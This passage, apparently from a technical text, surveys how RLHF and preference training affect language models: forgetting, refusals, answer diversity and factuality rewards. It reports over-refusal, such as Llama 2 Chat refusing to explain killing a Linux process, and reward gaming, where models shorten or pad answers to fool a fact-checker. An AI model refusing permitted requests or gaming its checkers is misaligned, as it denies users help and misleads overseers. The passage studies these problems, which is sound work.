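| Judging what follows from a passage (RTE) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

On SQuADv2 and translation, the PPO model scored 13 to 14 points below the supervised one. On DROP, most of the loss was already there after supervised fine-tuning, so comparisons between answers can't be the whole cause of the tax. RTE scores rose. (The supervised column isn't exactly the model that PPO started from, which had made two passes through the example answers instead of 16 and had some pretraining text mixed in.)

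Part of the loss may be stylistic. One DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that answers correctly in a full sentence loses points because the test scores how closely its words match the expected answer. When the prompt included worked examples, the supervised model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, so it had evidently kept the skill. The PPO model still trailed at 27.8.

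The KL penalty should limit such side effects, but it measures only changes in the policy's answers to the training prompts. If few of those prompts ask for a translation, the policy can become much worse at translating with little increase in the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, from 0.02 to 2 in their smallest model. The model's reward dropped sharply, yet its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered.

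Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during reinforcement learning, by adding one term to the objective:

γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining texts x

This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so it rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. As the table shows, this recovered most of the losses on SQuADv2 and translation but little on DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, the mixed model matched GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and came within two points of it on DROP. Labelers liked it about as much as the plain PPO model. But when the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

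The alignment tax also depends on the model's size. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests, while their larger models kept or improved theirs. But InstructGPT had losses even at 175 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't protect a model. Yong Lin and colleagues (2023) found a remedy that takes less compute than mixing in text. They averaged the weights of a model before and after RLHF, which gave a better compromise between reward and retained skills than the more elaborate methods they compared.

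### Choosing which skills to keep

Preference training continued to weaken other skills in some models after InstructGPT. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert quotes a 2023 report on the Qwen models in which DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. He adds that preference training with abundant data, or in repeated rounds, can improve chat while weakening maths and coding. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, chose to release the version with better scores in maths, code and reasoning over versions that did best on chat tests graded by a language model.

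More recent recipes have largely avoided the loss. Preference training raised scores across a broad set of tests for Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, and in Tülu 3 the gains included maths, coding and instruction-following. Lambert co-wrote the Tülu 3 paper, so he has a stake in this account, but the models are open for others to test. The improvement is partly because developers now measure these skills and reject versions that lose them, which doesn't protect skills that nobody tests.

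### Forgetting under imitation and reinforcement

Controlled experiments from 2025 found that reinforcement learning damages old skills less than supervised fine-tuning does, the opposite of what InstructGPT's scores on reading and translation suggest. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies imitated example answers, and others learned from a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The researchers then tested all the copies on six unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and a programming test. At the same level of skill on the new task, the copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old performance, while those trained by imitation lost a substantial part of it. The gap was widest for maths.

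The question about Afonso's mother shows why. Suppose the policy answers "Dulce" 24% of the time and "Dulce of Barcelona" 6%, and otherwise answers wrongly or abstains. Training with a reward that accepts both wordings scales them up in proportion, to 80% and 20%. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then log(1/0.30), or 1.2. Training the policy to imitate example answers that all read "Dulce of Barcelona" pushes that wording to 100%, and the divergence is log(1/0.06), or 2.8. Both policies are now always right, but imitation has moved the policy more than twice as far from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward ends at the successful policy closest to the starting one.

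Distance predicted forgetting well. In a small image-recognition network that learned to sort digits into odd and even, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognising clothes. (This was the divergence with the two policies swapped, KL(π₀ ‖ π), which predicted slightly better than the usual version.) In the language models it explained 71%. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network to imitate the correct labels closest to its existing guesses, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers to learn from mattered more than the algorithm.

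Lai and colleagues (2025) had proposed a different explanation, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods. With or without wrong answers, the methods that trained on the model's own current answers caused less forgetting than those that trained on fixed answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to the use of the model's own answers rather than the KL penalty, and suggests that collecting fresh answers once per pass through the data may be enough. One of the fixed-answer methods was closely related to DPO, so DPO on an old set of comparisons may also cause more forgetting, although the Tülu 3 results show that it needn't lower overall scores.

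The experiments in *RL's Razor* involved no human feedback, which may explain why InstructGPT fared worse. A yes-or-no reward stops changing the policy once every answer succeeds, but a reward model nearly always scores some answers above others and so can keep changing it. The failure of InstructGPT's much larger KL penalty is harder to explain. If divergence on the training prompts determined forgetting, limiting that divergence should have protected the policy's old skills. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the relationship between divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models.

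In supervised fine-tuning, it now seems possible to reduce forgetting with little loss of other skills. Kaplan and colleagues protected known facts by penalizing drift in the model's outputs, and this did not make the model worse at following instructions. A judge model preferred its answers to a reference 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% without the penalty. Training only the attention layers, which pass information between words, protected facts slightly better, but the preference rate fell to 47.2%. Penalizing changes to the weights instead of the outputs worked much less well.

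### Refusing and hedging

Raters who reward expressions of uncertainty can train a model to hedge even when the answer is fairly obvious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came partly from the human feedback, because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility".

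On TruthfulQA, the "I have no comment" instruction cut false answers from the largest InstructGPT model trained with PPO alone from 24.5% to 5.6%, but answers that were both true and informative also fell, from 75.2% to 58.8%. Losing about 16 useful answers per hundred questions to avoid 19 false ones is worthwhile only if errors carry a fairly high penalty. With the same instruction, the version with pretraining text mixed in became both less truthful and less informative. Automatic graders produced all the TruthfulQA scores. GPT-5-mini lost far fewer correct answers for each wrong one it avoided on SimpleQA, where only about 9% of the answers it withheld would have been right. SimpleQA is a harder test, so the comparison doesn't show that training improved, but it does show that a model can be much more selective about what it withholds than InstructGPT was.

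Refusals on safety grounds caused more complaints. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program, because it treated the request as one to harm a living being. Lambert attributes such refusals, which people usually blamed on RLHF, to an overly cautious period when safety was one of the few things developers could reliably steer with the method. On his account, the cause is again what the reward favoured, not reinforcement learning itself. He reports that the problem faded quickly and that tests such as XSTest now measure it, though he gives no refusal rates.

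### Less varied answers

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar inputs better than supervised ones but produced much less varied outputs.

Under the formula for the best policy, a slight preference among raters can greatly reduce variety. Suppose a policy is equally likely to open a story in two ways, and raters prefer the first 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. With β = 0.1, the probability of the first opening rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, it rises to 99.3%. Actual training doesn't go this far, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction. A larger β preserves more variety but gives up some reward.

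Reinforcement learning in general causes this sharpening, and human preferences supply small differences in taste for it to amplify. A reward that accepts both openings would leave them at 50% each. Even under such a reward, answers can become more uniform if the policy starts with some wrong answers that training removes. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether posts and accounts broke Meta's rules. After supervised fine-tuning, a single answer was right 72% of the time, and at least half of 32 answers were right in 77% of cases. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 82% and 83%, so drawing more answers made almost no difference. This consistency is an advantage for a yes-or-no decision, but a novelist asking for 32 opening lines would want more variety.

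### Faithful summaries and good stories

A reward for sticking to the source can make a model worse at tasks that require invention. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict at Huawei in *HARPO*. They trained a judge model to find unsupported passages in answers based on a source text and to compare pieces of creative writing. They then used the judge to reward copies of Qwen3-4B. The first two columns of the table give the share of outputs in which the judge found a hallucination. The last two give scores on creative writing and on difficult general requests.

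| Reward | Summaries with hallucination | Answers with hallucination | Creative writing | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.3% | 3.3% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Faithfulness only | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Writing only | 24.3% | 2.7% | 43.4% | 11.5% |
| Average of the two | 3.7% | 0.9% | 28.8% | 5.6% |
| HARPO | 1.1% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 12.4% |

Rewarding faithfulness alone nearly halved the creative writing score, and rewarding writing alone more than tripled hallucination in summaries. Both cases used the same model and algorithm, so the losses came from the choice of reward. Answers also grew steadily longer under the writing reward and became shorter under the faithfulness reward.

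Averaging the two rewards lets good writing offset made-up content. Suppose a tenth of a summary is made up, but it has the best possible writing score. Its faithfulness reward is −0.1 and its writing reward is 1, for an average of 0.45. A dull but faithful summary gets 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5, which is only 0.05 higher. HARPO adds the writing reward only if the judge finds no hallucination, so the partly made-up summary gets −0.1 and the dull one gets 1.

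The order of training also mattered. HARPO starts with 95% creative writing prompts and ends with 5%. When Yu and colleagues reversed the order, the writing score rose to 34.3%, but hallucination in summaries rose to 9.6%, higher than before any training. The skill trained last improved while the earlier one got worse, much as in the experiments on forgetting.

HARPO improved on the original model in all four columns, so the conflict can be avoided. But hallucination probably fell less than it appears, because the judge that gave the rewards also counted the hallucinations in the final evaluation. It caught only 61% of the summaries that people had labelled as containing a hallucination, and a policy can learn to produce the kind it misses. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

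### Following instructions and keeping to the facts

In the Meta study, Liu and colleagues found another conflict, in a narrow setting. Each of the three tasks required a yes-or-no decision on whether content broke a particular policy. The prompt contained the policy, the content and a series of steps the model had to reason through before deciding. The researchers checked whether the reasoning followed the instructions and whether it kept to the facts in the policy. Departures from those facts are closed-domain hallucinations. The main reward was for a final decision that matched the correct label, and the researchers used no KL penalty because their models did better without one.

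Models that went straight to reinforcement learning increasingly ignored or invented instructions. Those that had supervised fine-tuning first kept to the required structure but made more unsupported claims, producing tidy explanations that led to the right label without a sound basis in the policy. Liu and colleagues judged the outputs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and an automatic hallucination detector, and they present the trend only in charts.

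Explanations also shrank during training, from about 250 words to fewer than 50. This made factual errors appear to fall, because a shorter explanation contains fewer claims to check. The reward depended on the final label, not on people's preferences between answers, so a bad explanation received the same reward as a good one when the label was right.

Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards for the required format, a suitable length, and reasoning that met a list of criteria, usually judged by a language model. On one task, a combined measure of violations caught and false alarms avoided rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for one Qwen model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, compared with rewarding only the label and format, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The measure covers the models' decisions but not their explanations, and Liu and colleagues don't report hallucination rates for the models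 trained with the fuller reward.

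## Do rewards that check facts work better than human preference?

When answers can be checked, rewarding correct ones usually reduces hallucination more than rewarding the ones people prefer, but only if "I don't know" earns a higher reward than a wrong answer. To check an answer to the question about Afonso's mother, a program only has to look for Dulce's name. A biography of Afonso may contain twenty claims, some true and some invented, so researchers have to score each claim separately.

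### Scoring a biography

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, automated this scoring because human scoring is slow and expensive. In an earlier project, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

The model first writes ten short biographies of the same person. GPT-3.5 splits each one into individual claims, for example that Afonso was the third king of Portugal, that his father was Sancho I and that his mother was Urraca. A small Llama model trained for fact-checking compares each claim with the person's Wikipedia article, and the biography's score is the share of claims that the article supports. If the article supports two of these three claims, the score is 0.67.

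Tian and colleagues then compare each pair of biographies of the same person and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, leaving out ties. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yield up to 13,320 comparisons without any human judgement. DPO then uses these comparisons in the same way as it uses raters' choices.

A second version of the method needs no Wikipedia article. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as who Afonso's mother was, and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If 12 of the 20 answers name Urraca, the score is 0.6. This relies on calibration, meaning that the model is more likely to be right when it keeps giving the same answer, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. The score also doesn't depend on which answer the biography gave,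 so a biography that names Dulce gets the same 0.6 as one that names Urraca.

### First comparisons with preference training

Tian and colleagues tested both versions on biographies of 59 new people and on questions about medical conditions. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. Meta trained the Chat model on human preferences.

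| Model | Biographies, right / wrong | Medical answers, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.8 / 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 9.6 / 5.5 |
| Claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 3.5 |
| Claims checked for consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

With the Wikipedia check, the share of wrong claims was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. This comparison favours the new method because its models were trained on these two tasks, while Llama 2 Chat is a general assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied the Wikipedia-based training to Llama 2 Chat itself, wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography, but only from 5.5 to 5.25 per medical answer.

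Human raters also found the improvement that the automatic checker had measured. With the relevant Wikipedia article in front of them, they judged an older Llama model's biographies 58% accurate after supervised fine-tuning and 85% accurate after the factuality training. For medical answers, the figures were 66% and 84%. The writing became drier, however, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

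An assistant has to do much more than write accurate biographies, so in *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) added fact-checking to the training of a general assistant, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. For comparison, they trained an ordinary version with supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers, followed by DPO. The model itself judged which answers were better for DPO, so the comparison tests ordinary preference training but not human raters.

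The ordinary DPO stage made the assistant more helpful, with an automatic judge preferring its answers to the supervised model's 73% of the time. But in its biographies, right claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6 while wrong claims rose from 26.8 to 35.0. On a set of everyday factual requests, right claims rose faster than wrong ones, so the share that was right improved slightly. The judge favored longer, more detailed answers, and the extra detail included both true and made-up claims.

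FLAME first separates requests that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written examples with answers from the pretrained model and added pairs in which the preferred answer had the higher share of supported claims. The resulting assistant wrote biographies that averaged 25.9 right and 28.5 wrong claims, and the judge rated it about as helpful as the ordinary assistant. Training the original supervised model on only the factuality pairs cut wrong claims to 23.9, but the judge then preferred the ordinary assistant's answers almost 60% of the time.

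More than half of the claims in FLAME's biographies were still wrong. Llama 2 Chat, the only model in the study known to have learned from human preferences on a large scale, did worse, averaging 23.4 correct claims and 43.6 wrong ones per biography. Its training also differed in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to human preferences alone.

### Correcting preferences that favour a falsehood

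Developers who already have a large set of comparisons can correct it instead of starting again. Raters may prefer a fluent answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia to a bare "Canberra", and ordinary DPO will then teach the model to answer "Sydney". In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) started with a public collection of comparisons that combines judgements by people and by AI models. They had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers whenever only the rejected one was factual.

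They also changed DPO to put more weight on pairs in which only one answer is factual. The loss for such a pair is

−log σ(β × (m − λ))

Here σ is the logistic function, and m measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the factual answer relative to the hallucinated one. Ordinary DPO is the case λ = 0, which is still used when both answers are factual or both are hallucinated. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, an ordinary pair starts with half of its maximum influence on the model and has less than 1% once m reaches 50. A pair with λ = 100 starts with nearly full influence and still has 99% when m is 50.

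Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models tested, while the modified version produced a lower rate than ordinary DPO in all seven. Qwen2-7B's rate was 18.2% before training, 23.8% after ordinary DPO and 8.2% after the modified version. The modified version generally lowered the rate from its level before training, but Gemma-2-2B's rose slightly, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

GPT-4o-mini also judged the final answers, so a model that had learned to repeat GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would look more factual than it was. TruthfulQA is a more independent check because it has its own answer key. Qwen2.5-14B's score on one of the TruthfulQA multiple-choice measures rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real.

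### Separating ignorance from error

The methods so far reward one answer for being more accurate than another. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards on short factual questions that a model could also decline to answer. The right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". The TruthRL reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a penalty of L = 1. For both rewards, a language model checked the answers against known solutions.

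The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose that, in four answers to the question about Afonso's mother, the policy names Urraca twice, names Dulce once, and abstains once.

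| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Difference from average | TruthRL reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dulce | 1 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Urraca (twice) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages "I don't know" and the wrong name equally. TruthRL's reward slightly encourages "I don't know" because the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. If right answers outnumbered wrong ones, the average would be above zero and the same reward would discourage abstaining. The policy therefore learns to abstain on questions it would usually get wrong.

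Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B across all four sets, in per cent, with and without retrieved documents.

| Training | No documents: right / wrong / abstained | With documents: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 |
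| RLHF | 20.7 / 57.8 / 21.5 | 42.9 / 49.6 / 7.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |

Wei and colleagues measure truthfulness as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. TruthRL raised the average score across the four sets from −20.9 to 10.5 without documents and from −16.4 to 25.6 with them. On CRAG alone, with documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and the score rose from 5.3 to 37.2.

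Rewarding a model for correct facts doesn't guarantee less hallucination than rewarding it for human preference, because the model can respond by guessing more. The right-or-wrong reward, which checked every answer against the truth, left Qwen2.5 7B with more wrong answers than RLHF did, both with and without documents. Llama also gave more wrong answers without documents, but slightly fewer with them.

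DPO also gained much less from fact-checking than GRPO did. When given documents, Llama answered 51.1% of questions wrongly after DPO on a fixed set of answers, compared with 18.8% after TruthRL. Collecting fresh answers between rounds lowered DPO's figure to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. TruthRL scores the model's current answers throughout training, so it can stop rewarding abstention on a question once the model begins to get it right.

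The value of the abstention reward lets a developer choose how cautious the model should be. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty L | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend the middle value, L = 1, because it gave the best truthfulness score. But that score also deducts one point for each wrong answer, so it favors a model trained with L = 1. If it deducted three points instead, the most cautious model would score highest, with 3.1 points per hundred questions compared with −1.6 for the L = 1 model.

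A poor checker can also make a model too cautious. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrong, abstained on nearly all the rest and got almost none right. The rules probably rejected many correct answers with unexpected wording, so that trying to answer tended to earn less reward than abstaining.

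With a good checker, TruthRL also worked on a larger model. It lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama's average rate of wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0%, below GPT-5's 28.3%. GPT-5 still had a higher truthfulness score (36.8 versus 29.9) because it got many more questions right.

### Reasoning models and the reward for a right answer

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them largely with rewards for correct final answers. In 2025 several research groups reported that this training can make hallucination worse. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini among the evidence that such models hallucinate more than their base models. The paper suggests that an early mistake in a long chain of reasoning leads to more mistakes later.

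The results from Wei and colleagues suggest a simpler cause: the reward gives no credit for abstaining. Every question ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, so the share of wrong answers rises whenever abstentions fall by more than right answers rise. Without documents, training with the right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's share of right answers by 4.6 points but cut its abstentions from 14.8% to zero, so wrong answers rose by about 10 points. With documents, right answers rose by 14.5 points and abstentions fell by 8.1, so wrong answers fell by about 6. A reward for correct answers can therefore raise or lower hallucination, depending on how much the model can still improve.

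Experiments by Wang and colleagues help separate the two explanations. They retrained two small reasoning models, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. On short questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. This is equivalent to L = 0.11, so guessing scores higher on average than refusing only if the model has more than a 10% chance of being right.

| Model | Test | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
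|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | TriviaQA | 36.5% → 45.9% | 61.5% → 27.9% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | SimpleQA | 1.9% → 2.2% | 51.1% → 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA | 33.7% → 45.4% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 2.7% → 1.8% | 70.6% → 13.0% |

Before retraining, fewer than 4% of Qwen's attempted answers on SimpleQA were right, so even a tenth of a point for refusing was more than most of its guesses earned. After retraining, the models still reasoned before answering, but their wrong answers fell by more than half. Long reasoning therefore doesn't have to lead to a high hallucination rate, though mistakes may still build up during the reasoning.

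OpenAI's reasoning models also differ widely in how readily they guess. The o4-mini model guessed at almost every SimpleQA question, while the GPT-5 models were more cautious. Readers therefore can't tell much about how often a model hallucinates from the label "reasoning model" unless they also know what its developers rewarded.

Wang and colleagues found that checking the reasoning itself took a lot of computation and was unreliable. When they verified every claim in the chain of reasoning, models became more faithful to supplied texts but less accurate on open questions. Reasoning models often propose ideas they later reject, and the checker may have counted these as false claims. Having the model summarise its reasoning and checking only the summary gave more balanced results.

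### Gaming the checker

The easiest way to avoid false claims is to make fewer claims. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, a biography that states only that Afonso was a king of Portugal gets the maximum reward. For long answers, Wang and colleagues used a stricter reward of 1 if the checker found support for every claim and 0 otherwise, which favours short answers even more. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of containing no error, and an answer with four has an 81% chance.

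They anticipated this and deducted up to 0.2 points for answers with little information. But in the example, cutting the answer from ten claims to four gains 0.21 points on average, so even the full deduction is slightly less than that gain. The trained models did write much shorter answers. The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were right.

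| Test | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | Right claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Other open questions | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

The model clearly improved on the biographies, where it wrote half as many claims and still got more of them right. But on questions about a supplied text, it left out nearly half of the correct information it used to give. The share of biographies without a false claim is also inflated, because the model refused about 30% of these requests and each refusal counts as having no false claims.

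Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. The first used a language model as a judge and rewarded each new answer that the judge found more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. The second rewarded the model according to how many claims it made relative to the original. Answers became longer, but accuracy fell below that of every other version on all three tests. None of the penalties removed the conflict between accuracy and informativeness, so a developer still has to decide how much information to give up for one fewer error.

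Short answers can be a sign of caution rather than a trick. Lin and colleagues noticed that their assistant wrote briefly about Marianne McAndrew, an actress about whom it probably knew little, and at length about the much better known Ji Sung, as a careful person would. Average length doesn't show whether a model is being careful in this way or has become vague about everything, so a fair test has to count what the model leaves out on topics it knows well.

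A model can also pad an answer with safe but irrelevant facts, as in the biographies described in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* When Tian and colleagues evaluated medical answers, they guarded against this by counting a correct claim only if GPT-3.5 also judged it relevant. The same check works as part of a reward, but it brings back a judgement about what the user wants to know, which can't be checked against a source text.

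### New facts, recall and abstention

A model may give fewer false answers because it has learned new facts, because it more reliably recalls facts it already had, or because it abstains at better times. Reinforcement learning has the strongest record on abstention. Without documents, TruthRL's entire improvement on Llama came from abstaining, while accuracy fell by about a point. With documents, the model abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. Wang and colleagues followed MiMo's training step by step and found that it learned to abstain faster than it learned anything else. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only after that.

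But learning to abstain in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. When Wang and colleagues added unanswerable maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song and colleagues, 2025) to their training, Qwen3-4B went from recognising 5.5% of such problems to 74.2%. In a separate experiment, they included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts, then left it out of the test. The model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. It had apparently learned to follow the instruction without learning to notice in general when it can't answer. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the model's system prompt, which is easy for a developer to do.

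There is also good evidence that factuality training improves recall. Tian and colleagues tested their models on people who didn't appear in that training, and the Wikipedia-based version made 17.1 correct claims per biography, up from 12.2 after supervised fine-tuning. The additional facts can't have come from the training pairs, so the model must already have contained them. This agrees with the formula for the best policy, under which training can make existing answers more likely but can't create missing ones.

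Lin and colleagues made a model much less accurate when they tried to use preferences to teach it facts it lacked. They first gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 retrieved documents to use while writing biographies, which raised the share of correct claims from 39% to 55%. Then they used DPO to train the model to prefer these biographies to ones it had written without documents. After this training, only 23.5% of its claims were correct when it wrote without documents. When they instead chose both the preferred and rejected biographies from those it had written without documents, 41.6% of its claims were correct.

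The better biographies contained details that the model couldn't have supplied from memory. The model seems to have learned to include such details and to invent them when it didn't know them, much as Schulman feared would happen when a model imitates answers it doesn't know. It became less truthful even though its training examples were more truthful. Fact-checking every example therefore doesn't prevent this problem if the examples go beyond what the model knows.

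Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, tried to teach a model new facts by continuing its pretraining with added penalties for false answers. They argue that common facts in the training data crowd out rare ones. If a corpus mentions brand A's red shoes a thousand times as often as brand B's blue ones, a model may learn to continue "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. Their method finds the wrong answers a model most readily gives to a type of question, pairs them with the right answer, and applies DPO, while also training the model to predict the right answer with the ordinary pretraining loss.

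One of their examples shows why a reward alone would not be enough. When the model was asked what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among its 50 most likely responses, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. A policy that samples its own answers would never produce the correct one, so the reward could not reinforce it.

The table compares the parts of the method on PopQA, using Qwen3-4B before instruction training. The last column shows how often the right answer appeared among the 50 most likely responses.

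| Training | Accuracy | Right answer in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Ordinary pretraining loss alone | 30.0% | 60.4% |
| PretrainRL (both) | 37.7% | 66.4% |

DPO alone made the model worse on both measures. DPO trains the model only to widen the gap in likelihood between the right and wrong answers, so it can make the wrong one less likely without making the right one more likely. On another set of facts, from Wikidata, DPO alone raised accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8%, but the right answer again appeared less often in the top 50. On PopQA, most of the new knowledge comes from the pretraining loss, and the penalty for wrong answers then helps the model rank the right one first.

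The penalty was useful, but these scores are probably weak evidence about facts outside the training set. Liu and colleagues trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions, apparently the same ones they used for testing, so a model could do well by memorising the answers. They also didn't measure how often the model declined to answer, and a model that answers 38% of questions correctly may give wrong answers to the other 62%. Other skills suffered moderately, with scores falling by less than half a point on a broad knowledge exam and by nearly 6 points on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

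Retrieved documents can also make up for missing knowledge by supplying information the model doesn't need to store, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to use them better. TruthRL raised Llama's accuracy by almost 7 points on average with documents, but didn't improve it without them. Qwen's accuracy fell slightly in both cases.

### Where nothing can check the answer

The Wikipedia check works for biographies of well-known people because a reliable article exists about each one. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to apply in specialised fields or to loosely structured tasks, where good sources are difficult to find. The consistency check doesn't need a source, but it can only measure how consistently the model gives the same answer. A model that has learned a false medical claim from many web pages may repeat it in all 20 of its answers.

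Some requests have no correct answer to check against. The requests that FLAME's sorting step classed as not factual include how a child would feel after a fall, a three-minute story about developers eating pizza, and whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems. For these, Lin and colleagues used human-written examples and ordinary preferences. When they skipped the sorting and rewarded factual accuracy on every request, the share of correct claims in biographies rose by about 2 points, but the judge's preference for the assistant fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

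A single answer can also mix factual claims with other content. Lin and colleagues tried to leave sentences such as "Of course." out of the fact-check, but their classifier made so many mistakes that biographies became less accurate. An essay about the internet and engagement is even harder to check, because a checker can verify its dates and statistics but not whether it gives them the right weight or leaves out the best opposing argument. A model can also mislead using only true statements, as the paltering shop assistant did. For faults like these, a developer still depends on people to judge which answer is better, or on a model trained to predict their judgments.
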